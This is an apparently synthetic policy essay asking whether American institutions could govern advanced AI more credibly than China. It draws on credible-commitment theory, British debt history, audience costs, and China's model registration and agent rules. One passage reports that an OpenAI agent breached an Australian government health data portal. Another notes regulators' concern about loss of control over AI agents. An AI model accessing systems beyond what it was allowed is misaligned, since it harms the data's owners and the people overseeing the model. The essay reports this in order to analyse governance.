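# Could the United States Govern Advanced AI More Credibly Than China?

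## What the question asks

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, as well as today's leading systems on the way to that level. Companies in the United States and China train the most capable of these systems, and people everywhere have to judge how far they can rely on the two governments' promises about them. That judgement depends partly on each country's oversight system, meaning the laws, bodies and practices that let someone other than an AI system's developer or user inspect, limit or stop the AI system.

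The claim has two parts. The first is that American institutions (elections, courts, Congress, a free press, state governments) could oversee advanced AI in a way that outsiders would find more credible than China's oversight. The second is that this credibility would give leaders, officials, companies and scientists in China reason to act differently. This differs from the more familiar argument that democracies must stay ahead in AI, because a country can lead without others believing what it says it will do with its lead. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes the more familiar argument on the ground that staying ahead lets democracies shape the rules and norms for AI.

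The word "could" is important because it makes this a question about capability. A country may have courts able to bind an AI company but no statute for them to apply. So someone can accept that American institutions are capable of credible oversight and still think poorly of their record.

### Credible commitment

A promise is a credible commitment when others expect its makers to keep it because breaking it would hurt them or be impossible. For example, a landlord has no reason to trust a stranger who promises to leave a flat undamaged. If the tenant puts down two months' rent as a deposit, the landlord can believe the promise without judging his character, because damage would now cost the tenant money. The deposit works only if the landlord can inspect the flat and the tenant would miss the money, so it might no longer deter a tenant who became rich during the lease.

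*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe. A government could therefore bind itself in secret and gain no credibility, or be trusted without deserving it. Credibility also comes in degrees. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary need not be certain of American good conduct, and that enough confidence to keep it from starting a preventive war might suffice. The United States would govern AI "more credibly" than China if it gave the same audience better grounds for expecting the same kind of promise to hold. It could do so and still not give a nervous rival as much confidence as that rival would need.

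### The safety promise and the restraint promise

The question concerns two promises. The safety promise is to keep AI systems under human control and prevent them from causing accidents, and the restraint promise is not to use an AI lead to threaten another state's survival. The restraint promise addresses the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether AI could ever provide such a lead, but argue that the fear of one could itself be dangerous.

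Outsiders can trust a state to use AI with restraint and still doubt that it can keep AI safe. In 2026, Australia said that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. Australia is a military ally of the United States, and its officials have little reason to fear that an American president would use AI to threaten Australia's survival, but they do have reason to wonder whether American companies can control the systems they build.

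In the opposite case, a Chinese official could fully believe Anthropic's safety promise and become more worried about restraint, because a system that reliably does what its owner wants is also a better weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the most vocal American executives on the dangers of AI. He also favours using it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

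The two promises also involve different interests. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observes that both countries benefit from preventing AI systems from acting in ways their creators did not intend. Many other dangerous uses, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack or recruiting intelligence sources through highly persuasive AI, have military or intelligence value, and he expects neither government to give them up. Each side gains when the other keeps a promise on safety and loses little by keeping its own, but keeping a promise of restraint may mean giving up something a government wants.

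### Who needs overseeing and who needs convincing

Oversight has to reach two kinds of actor. The more obvious kind is frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei ranking AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, know best how to use their models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

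The other is the government, which can buy these companies' systems or commandeer them. Patell and Guest cite military awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officials can also intervene in a company's decisions about its own products. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even where a company's ties to the government are weak, a rival may assume they are strong. After the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. A rule that bound Anthropic but not the Pentagon would do little to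 support the restraint promise.

The audiences differ in what they want to know and how much they can find out. Americans would live with the effects of any accident at home, and they can vote, sue or read leaked memos. Allies depend on American protection and, increasingly, on American software, so they care about both promises, but they cannot vote in American elections. Actors in China cannot make American officials answer questions, and their concerns vary. The leadership will care most about restraint, while a laboratory scientist or a regulator may care more about whether American developers have found safety methods that work.

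A government's promises to other countries also depend on its domestic rules. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before either government could send warnings, it would need to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents.

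### How the two countries organise AI and power

In the United States, a few large private companies build the leading models. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed figure, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index as summarised in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Political authority is divided among Congress, which writes federal law; the president, who runs the executive agencies and the armed forces; the courts, which can overrule either; and the fifty states, which pass their own laws. Voters can replace most of these officials. These bodies have often opposed one another on AI. According to Werbach, the Trump administration rolled back federal AI governance efforts and narrowed official safety work to cybersecurity and the control of AI systems, while Republicans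 in Congress tried to bar states from legislating on AI for ten years. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls the American approach largely reactive, in that the country waits for courts to decide how existing law applies.

Companies build the leading Chinese models too, among them Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the e-commerce group Alibaba. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Universities and state-backed programmes play a larger part than in the United States, and state funding probably makes the country's total spending much higher than the disclosed private sum. The Chinese Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts, the ministries, the armed forces and the main news organisations. Chinese regulators have adopted binding rules faster than American ones.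 Under model registration, providers must file and test certain AI models with regulators before offering them to the public, and Drexel notes that the rules require AI to "uphold core socialist values". These rules give the party power over companies, but no court or newspaper independent of the party can hold its leaders to a promise about their own use of AI.

The best models are American, by a margin of months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14. Tests in 2026 gave fairly similar results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in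 June, roughly equal to one that OpenAI had released six months earlier. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

Some measures show almost no gap. The Stanford index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's estimate of 3% in October, based on the LiveBench test, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. However, a small difference in score can't be converted into a length of time, and it can hide a larger difference on harder work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network in July,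 it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Cyber attacks are also closer than puzzle-solving to what the restraint promise is about.

CAISI is part of one of the two rival governments, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI reported a widening gap when an independent index showed a steady one. But Epoch AI independently arrives at a similar estimate, so six to nine months is a reasonable working figure for the US lead in late 2026. That is far short of a decisive strategic advantage. The promise of restraint concerns a lead that the United States might gain later, but Chinese leaders have to decide now whether to believe that promise.

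### The claim as a chain

For American oversight to alter what happens in China, five things have to hold in turn.

1. Institutions constrain conduct. Courts, legislatures, regulators and voters stop companies and presidents from doing things they would otherwise do. The evidence lies in the AI laws that Congress and the states have passed or abandoned, in what developers did when a rule stood to cost them money, and in how presidents behaved when judges or Congress opposed them.
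2. Outsiders can see that they do. This depends on what courts, companies and journalists publish, and on whether a rival could carry out verification, meaning checks that do not rely on the promiser's word.
3. Beliefs inside China change. What Chinese officials and scholars write about American politics bears on this, and so does the history they would draw on: how often democracies have kept their promises to rivals.
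4. Incentives change. Patell and Guest warn that governments afraid of American dominance may develop and deploy AI more recklessly in order to keep pace. If the fear eased, so would that reason to hurry. For companies, scientists and regulators, the relevant evidence concerns their markets, careers and official duties.
5. Choices change. Someone in China slows a project, publishes a test result or accepts an inspection that he would otherwise have refused. The evidence is what Chinese actors have done so far, and whether they did it in response to anything American.

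A chain of five links is fragile even when each link seems likely to hold. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the value would remain if a link failed, since a law that stops a reckless developer protects Americans even if no one in Beijing knows about it.

The chain can fail at its first step if government acts too slowly, because a constraint that arrives two model generations late may have little effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that AI models took four years to go from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

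Stricter AI rules in China would be hard to attribute to American credibility, because Chinese officials may tighten them for domestic reasons. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that these officials have their own worries about AI as a threat to security and governance.

The choices at the end of the chain limit what Americans can do. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows, since Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise overtake them. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Credible Chinese restraint would make that question less pressing, and Chinese leaders have the same reason to want credible restraint from the United States.

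### Three views

People who accept this description of the problem still disagree about which government is more credible. Some think American checks are more credible, because a president or company that breaks a public promise must face judges, legislators, reporters and voters whom neither controls. Political scientists call the resulting penalty an audience cost. Others think Chinese control is more reliable, because a party with authority over companies, regulators and courts can enforce its decisions. Sceptics of both views argue that neither system can be credible without outside checking, because advanced AI could make a state so strong that the penalties binding it today would no longer matter to it.

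## The view that American checks make promises believable

People who find American promises more believable than Chinese ones usually point first to the limits on what an American government can do. A president who promises to keep AI models open to outside inspection may change his mind. But if Congress has put the promise into law, he needs Congress to repeal it, and a court can order his officials to obey it in the meantime. Outsiders can then rely on the promise without trusting the president. The argument is much older than AI, and its best-known version is about kings who borrowed money.

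### Lending to a king

Lending to a king was risky because nobody could make him repay. A king who defaulted would find it harder to borrow again, which gave him some reason to repay. But *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains that this concern for reputation tended to fail in wartime, when a king who might lose his throne cared less about future loans.

Suppose that defaulting saves a king an amount D today, that each later year of good credit is worth b to him, and that he values next year's money at a fraction δ of this year's. His future credit is then worth bδ/(1−δ), and he repays only if that is more than D. For a secure king with δ = 0.95, good credit is worth 19 times b. For a king with an even chance of losing his throne within the year, δ is at most 0.5, so good credit is worth no more than b. Insecure kings therefore had the least reason to repay, and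 they were also the ones who most needed money.

England's Stuart kings behaved much as this predicts. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

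After Parliament removed James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to alter a loan or raise a tax. Parliament could also audit the Crown's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Parliament began to set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one such loan incorporated as the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts. A king who stopped paying interest on old loans would have had trouble spending new ones, because the money passed through the Bank, which his default would have ruined.

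The figures that North and Weingast collected show what happened to borrowing:

| Date | Government debt | Interest on government loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, small short-term loans only |
| 1693 | – | 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

Government debt rose from 2 or 3% of national income to roughly 100%. Lenders normally charge a higher rate to a borrower who wants much more money. Here the rate fell as the debt grew, and North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see lending to the government as far less risky. By the end of the Seven Years' War in 1763, the debt had reached £132.6 million, according to Our American Revolution's *The Price of Peace*.

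In *The Democratic Advantage*, Schultz and Weingast (2003) generalized this argument to rivalry between states. They argue that a government can borrow more, and so stay longer in a contest, when debtholders can punish leaders who default. The usual comparison is with France, whose kings remained free to break their agreements and often did. They paid interest of 6% or more when Britain paid 3 or 4%, according to MR Online's account of this literature. At those rates, £1 of annual interest supported between £25 and £33 of British debt but at most about £17 of French debt. France was the stronger power in 1690, but by 1765 it had lost Canada and Louisiana and was close to bankruptcy.

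The narrower finding about debt is the one that matters for AI, because it concerns whether people outside a government believed its promise enough to lend it their savings. It is also better supported than the claim, made by Weingast and Schultz in an article for the Hoover Institution, that the liberal state wins every protracted fight with an authoritarian one. That claim is too simple, since the Soviet Union was on the winning side against Nazi Germany.

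### When several bodies must agree

The United States has more of these checks than Britain had in 1700. If Congress required frontier developers to admit outside inspectors, a later president who wanted to end the inspections would need majorities in both the House and the Senate. Officials who ignored the law could face a lawsuit, and some states might keep similar rules. Each body that has to agree to a change is a veto point, and each additional veto point makes a sudden reversal less likely.

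But veto points preserve whatever is already in place. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) shows how this can hurt even lenders. If revenue falls and two chambers cannot agree on a new tax or a spending cut, the government defaults even though no one voted for it. In 2011 a rating agency downgraded American debt after months of argument between a Democratic president and a Republican House. *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* (Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, 2012) mentions this as a possible case of veto points making a country less credible.

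America's many veto points therefore make promises about AI more credible only when those promises have become law. They also make such laws hard to pass. A president who has promised restraint only in a speech can withdraw the promise without anyone's approval.

### Punishment, publicity and loss of office

James Fearon's 1994 article on domestic audiences and international disputes gave the idea of audience costs its standard form. In his model, two governments face each other in a crisis, and either can escalate, attack or back down at any moment. Each public step, such as a threat or a movement of troops, makes it more embarrassing for a leader to back down later in front of his own public. A leader who has no intention of fighting will therefore avoid such steps, so a leader who takes them reveals something about his intentions. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders suffer more for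 retreating, because voters can remove them, and that rivals can therefore learn more from what these leaders do in public.

The audience-cost model is about threats, and a restraint promise is nearly the opposite of a threat. Voters may despise a president who threatens a rival and then backs down, but they won't necessarily object if he promises to go easy on a rival and then presses his advantage, and some would probably approve. Audience costs therefore support the safety promise much better than the restraint promise, because Americans have reason to be angry about an AI accident that damages their power grid, whatever they think of China.

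Kenneth Schultz asked in 1999 whether democratic institutions constrain a government or inform outsiders about it. He preferred the second explanation, according to the reading notes archived at Wikisum. Under this explanation, an opposition party wants the government's job and has every reason to expose a bluff or a lie, so a foreign government can learn from what the opposition attacks and what it lets pass.

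The same would hold for promises about AI. A senator from the other party, a newspaper with a leaked memo and a plaintiff who obtains a company's documents in court all gain something by revealing a breach, and none of them takes instructions from the White House. Officials in Beijing could believe a promise without trusting any one of them, provided that people with opposed interests had looked for a breach and failed to find one. However, classified military programmes, which a worried rival would most want to know about, escape much of this scrutiny.

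Peaceful changes of power help in two further ways. A president who loses an election returns to private life, so he has less reason than a threatened king to sacrifice the future to survive a crisis. Governing parties also know that their opponents will inherit any power they create, so a party that expects to lose an election in four years may not want to leave behind an AI surveillance system that nobody oversees. But a new president may dislike his predecessor's promises, so outsiders can rely more on a promise that both parties support than on one that belongs to a single administration.

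The political scientist John Ikenberry applied similar reasoning to relations between states in *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars built the order that followed. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. Because strength fades and coercion uses up resources, Ikenberry argues that the winner may do better by accepting limits on its power. It joins institutions that restrict what it can do and give weaker states a say, and they in return accept an order that mostly suits the winner and may outlast its lead. He calls this strategic restraint, and he thinks democracies are better at it because other governments can see how they make decisions, can lobby the decision-makers, and have less reason to fear a sudden reversal of policy.

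The American alliances built after 1945 are Ikenberry's main example. They tied the United States to the defence of Western Europe and gave European governments regular access to American decisions. His argument fits the AI case well in one respect, since it concerns a leading state that wants others to tolerate its lead. But these alliances reassured countries on the American side, and the Soviet Union stayed outside them. An AI institution that bound the United States only to its allies would resemble NATO, and a Chinese leader would have no more reason to be reassured by it than Stalin had to be reassured by NATO.

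### Leading and being believed

Much of the writing that connects democracy with AI argues only that the United States should lead. A clear example is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for that year. In one, tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) have put American models 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models. In the other, the controls have stayed loose and Chinese companies are only a few months behind. Anthropic wants the wider lead, which would be at least roughly double the present one.

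Anthropic's reasons include safety. It argues that if the two countries are close in AI capability, companies will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects a large American lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing and improve the prospects for safety talks. It fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI could carry out surveillance and repression without relying on as many human enforcers.

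Each of these points could be right even if no Chinese official believed American promises, since leverage works even without trust. Anthropic does not explain why Beijing would believe in American oversight. Its proposal also makes that belief more necessary, because a two-year lead would give China more reason than a six-month lead to fear a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic describes an "overwhelming AI advantage" as a powerful deterrent to aggression, but a Chinese planner could read the same phrase as a description of the danger.

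Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", deals more directly with whether promises would be believed. He calls for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. An evaluator who works inside a company but doesn't answer to it could tell outsiders when the company breaks a safety promise. But Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He treats Chinese developers mainly as competitors to stay ahead of, and says little about how American restraint would look to them.

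The National Interest's *Why Democracies Dominate* argues that institutions are America's key advantage over China because they bring faster long-run growth, better access to finance, stronger alliances and better results in war. This is less directly relevant to credibility, since a country could have all four advantages and still frighten its rivals.

Drexel thinks the United States is better placed than China to lead in creating international controls on AI, partly because it has a global network of allies and a long record of technology diplomacy. He gives the nuclear example of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which laid the foundation for the International Atomic Energy Agency. He says the speech was also a public relations victory that pushed the Soviet Union into building reactors for other countries at great expense. A rival that suspects it is the target of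 such a manoeuvre will find the offer less reassuring, however useful the resulting agency is.

Nguyen's *Assuring Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why one kind of sceptical outsider, the foreign buyer, would find American oversight credible. China's model registration gives firms a clear route into the domestic market, but the state's approval loses its value abroad. A purchasing officer in Europe can't justify spending money on the basis of a certificate that his own superiors don't recognise. Nguyen argues that checks by independent bodies keep their value better abroad because the buyer doesn't have to trust the seller's government.

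Nguyen bases his proposal on American aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently and publishes its findings, and a separate system lets airline staff report near misses under legal protection. Foreign airlines adopted American standards because their insurers and partners wanted them to. Nguyen proposes a similar system for AI incidents, run by a board separate from the agencies that punish companies. The arrangement is itself a credible commitment, because companies will report their failures only if they believe the government won't use the reports against them. He notes that only Congress can write that protection into law.

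Nguyen describes what the United States could build. He says the country has no federal system for tracking AI failures across industries, and independent researchers produce the AI Incident Database, which recorded more than 360 incidents in 2025. The audience he has in mind also has narrower concerns than Beijing does. A German hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic tool works has a safety question that a good inspection report can answer, but a Chinese general could not learn from that report what the Pentagon intends to do with its next model.

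People who debate AI risk in online forums make a broader case. They argue that American checks, including the many non-profit groups that watch AI companies, could restrain a reckless project or a leader who tried to seize power with AI. They add that censorship in China would make it harder for the world to learn of an AI accident there, and compare this to the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. One reply is that the leading laboratories in both countries publish little, so the two are about equally opaque. That is a fair point about how companies train their models, but it is weaker for accidents, because an American company trying to hide one has to worry about former employees, reporters and lawsuits that a Chinese company would find much easier to contain.

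### A rival has no vote

The British case has a serious weakness as a comparison. The lenders who trusted the British government after 1688 had friends in Parliament, whereas China has no seat in Congress and nobody gets elected there by promising to protect Chinese interests.

Stasavage finds that Britain's credit after 1688 depended on which party held power. Government creditors belonged to the Whig party. When the rival Tories took over the ministry and won a landslide in the House of Commons in 1710, Bank of England shares fell by 20% in a few months. Interest rates on new government loans also rose, then fell after the Whigs returned to power in 1715. War can't easily explain the rise, because Britain had been fighting since 1702. In 1711 the Tory government converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company without giving the creditors a choice. All the veto points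 remained in place, but the creditors' allies no longer controlled them.

In France, a 1715 proposal to limit the monarchy was meant to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt, according to Stasavage, because creditors would have had few representatives in the proposed assembly. Adding a veto point doesn't help people if no one who holds a veto cares about them. *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt (2015)* uses the term "impartial" for the opposite view, that good institutions are enough, largely regardless of who controls them. The British and French evidence suggests that view is wrong.

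One answer is that foreign lenders have no vote either, yet they lend to democracies. Beaulieu and colleagues report that Moody's or Standard & Poor's rated the debt of democracies in 67% of country-years between 1987 and 2003, against 17% for autocracies. They argue that most autocracies stayed out of the international bond market because they expected unacceptable terms. Rated autocracies tended to have other attractions for lenders, such as oil, and their inflation averaged about 8% over a longer period, compared with 28% for rated democracies. This suggests that lenders tolerated economic weaknesses in democracies that would have kept an autocracy out of the market.

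The evidence is mixed, though. Beaulieu and colleagues also describe a study of 80 developing countries between 1971 and 1997 in which democracies rescheduled their debts more often than autocracies and paid about the same interest. Rated democracies were also nearly three times as rich per person, and the case for a democratic advantage in ratings depends partly on treating that wealth as a result of good institutions. Kalyanpur, in the newsletter *The Price of Power*, traces the problem to Schultz and Weingast's assumption that creditors are domestic, which is often untrue of developing countries today. The AI case also differs because a foreign lender with doubts can refuse to lend, while China can't avoid living alongside American AI.

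Stasavage's own account of why Parliament protected the creditors offers a better answer. Financiers held only 10 to 15% of the seats in the Commons, and most Whig members were landowners who could have cut their own taxes by defaulting. The landowners protected the debt anyway, and between 1708 and 1710 a Whig majority even raised the tax on land, because the financiers supported them on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. So people can protect a group whose interests they don't share if they have their own reasons to do so. Similarly, China could benefit from American checks without any representation if enough American voters, companies or officials also wanted the promise kept.

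This answer is convincing for the safety promise. Americans would be among the first victims of an AI system that escaped human control, so they would demand inspections for their own sake. China would benefit too, much as foreign passengers benefit from American aviation rules.

The answer is much weaker for the promise of restraint. Some Americans would want that promise kept, including exporters who sell to China, voters who fear a war and members of Congress who guard their power to declare one. The financiers could offer the Whigs reliable votes on other questions, but it is hard to see what these Americans could offer a president who believed AI had given him a chance to end the rivalry with China for good.

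## The view that a one-party state can control AI more reliably

The veto points that would protect an American AI law also make it hard to pass one. China's leaders don't have this difficulty. If they order an AI company to stop what it is doing, no independent court or opposition party can delay or block the order. People who trust Chinese control more than American control start from this advantage and argue that a government can't credibly promise that AI will stay safe unless it can make its own companies obey.

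The party has used this power against some of the country's largest companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a crackdown that began in 2020. Regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. The government also wrecked the private tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

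The state has used the same power over AI companies. After DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, officials in the company's home province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers, and some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. In April 2026, the government blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

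### The party's own reason to fear AI

Power over companies helps only if the party wants to use it for safety. Max Tegmark thinks the party does. He is an AI scientist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has called for a pause in advanced AI development. Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* reports his argument that the party wants above all to stay in control, and that developers are much closer to building AI that outsmarts people than to knowing how to control it. He concludes that such AI would threaten the party's rule, so the party would have reason to prevent it from being built even if the United States did not exist.

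Tegmark supports this with a story he heard from Elon Musk. In early 2023, Musk reportedly told senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence would end up running China instead of the party. Some of them had apparently never considered this, and Tegmark says that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The argument doesn't depend on this story, which is second-hand and wrong about when the first regulations came. China already had binding rules for recommendation algorithms in March 2022.

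Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, disagrees with Tegmark in the same article. She points out that people once wrongly predicted that China would hold back the internet because it threatened party rule. She expects China to try to dominate the most advanced AI while limiting what it may do at home. The internet is a good precedent for technology that the party can filter and monitor, but a weaker one for the kind of system Tegmark has in mind, which is assumed to be beyond anyone's control. Whether the precedent applies depends on what China's leaders believe about AI, and their regulators' work gives some indication of that.

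### How model registration works

The main tool is model registration, which rests on the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The text of these measures says little about the procedure. The fullest account comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and said that the process kept changing, but they agreed on its outline:

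1. A company works out whether it has to file. The duty covers generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this means nearly every chatbot or image generator that the public can use.
2. The company makes a basic algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
3. For a public generative model, a second and harder filing follows. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
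4. The company gives test accounts to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials, or possibly agencies they hire, question the model before its launch.
5. If the CAC dislikes the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, for as many rounds as it takes.
6. Once the CAC is satisfied, it publishes the registration and the company can open the service.

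Companies that build an application on someone else's registered model can use a lighter procedure, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which sells help with filings.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, described it as mere registration, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, observed that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews in Bit Wise support Sheehan's account. A company whose model does not pass can't launch it to the public, although the CAC never formally rejects anyone.

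Registrations of generative AI services rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, by Singer and Sheehan's count. The CAC publishes only successful registrations, so outsiders cannot tell how many models it has held back or why. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered. At least 60 of the rest may never have sought registration, because research institutions built them and may not have wanted to put them online.

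A draft national standard from May 2024 gives some idea of what developers have to show in their filings. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the draft lists 31 risks and applies its strictest requirements to political content. Developers must test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it as censorship changes. A model must refuse more than 95% of the questions it should refuse. Provincial regulators often want more, and the technology company NetEase advises its clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aim for a refusal rate of at least 97%.

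Developers run these tests themselves, and the standard doesn't require them to try to trick a model into misbehaving. The CAC also runs its own tests, which are probably harder, but all of Bit Wise's interviewees expected those to focus on content too.

The regulators keep some power after a service launches. Under the 2023 measures, companies must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Officials can issue warnings and order corrections. They can also suspend the service in serious cases or when a company refuses to correct a problem.

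### From chatbots to agents

China's rules have developed in steps, and they have not always become stricter. In April 2023, the CAC proposed that developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard that nobody could meet. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu, which had just released a chatbot, lobbied quietly for changes. The final version in July required only "effective measures" to increase the truth and accuracy of training data.

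Singer and Sheehan find that China's leaders tighten control when the economy is growing and Chinese technology looks strong, as they did from 2020, and loosen it when they feel behind. The 2023 measures came during an economic slump, eight months after ChatGPT had shown the leaders that China was behind. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the mood with an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The government also put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

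This cycle weakens the case that Chinese control is reliable. A state that relaxes its rules when it falls behind will relax them when its companies are most tempted to take risks. Between 2021 and 2023, the party became less willing to order a stop, although it remained just as able to do so.

Later rules were mostly narrow. In March 2025, regulators adopted a rule requiring companies to label AI-generated content with both visible notices and data embedded in the file. It took effect that September. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

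China's rules on human-like AI services, which cover AI companions and similar products that offer continuing emotional interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors, and they must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The largest fine is about $30,000, a small sum for a big technology company, but regulators can also shut down the service. Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised human-like agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps before the deadline. Few American regulators could expect such large companies to withdraw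 a popular feature so quickly.

With the arrival of AI agents, China's rules have come closer to addressing the dangers that worry Tegmark. According to AI Safety in China, agent safety became a national concern in early 2026 because of OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and open files on its user's computer. On 8 May, the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines for agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). An official explanation translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, lists loss of control over agents' behaviour among the reasons for issuing them. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions.

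In June, a Chinese national standard introduced digital identities for AI agents (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). In July, standard-setters published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. These would extend Chinese regulation beyond content and training data to systems that act on their own, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Work has also begun on a mandatory standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

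Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls China's AI rules as a whole the most extensive and detailed in the world, and judges that they did not dramatically slow innovation. He is probably right about innovation, because Chinese models stayed within months of the American frontier while companies were complying with the rules. This matters for the safety promise, because a government that believes it can regulate without losing ground is more likely to keep regulating. But the record is less impressive than it sounds, because the rules put most of their burden on services offered to the public and very little on the research that produces more capable models.

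### What the rules leave out

Article 2 of the 2023 measures explicitly exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China (Library of Congress, 2023). A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and let its staff use it for months before it has to register anything. According to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, regulators decide case by case on services sold only to other businesses. Latham & Watkins expects research and internal use to fall outside the rules on human-like AI as well.

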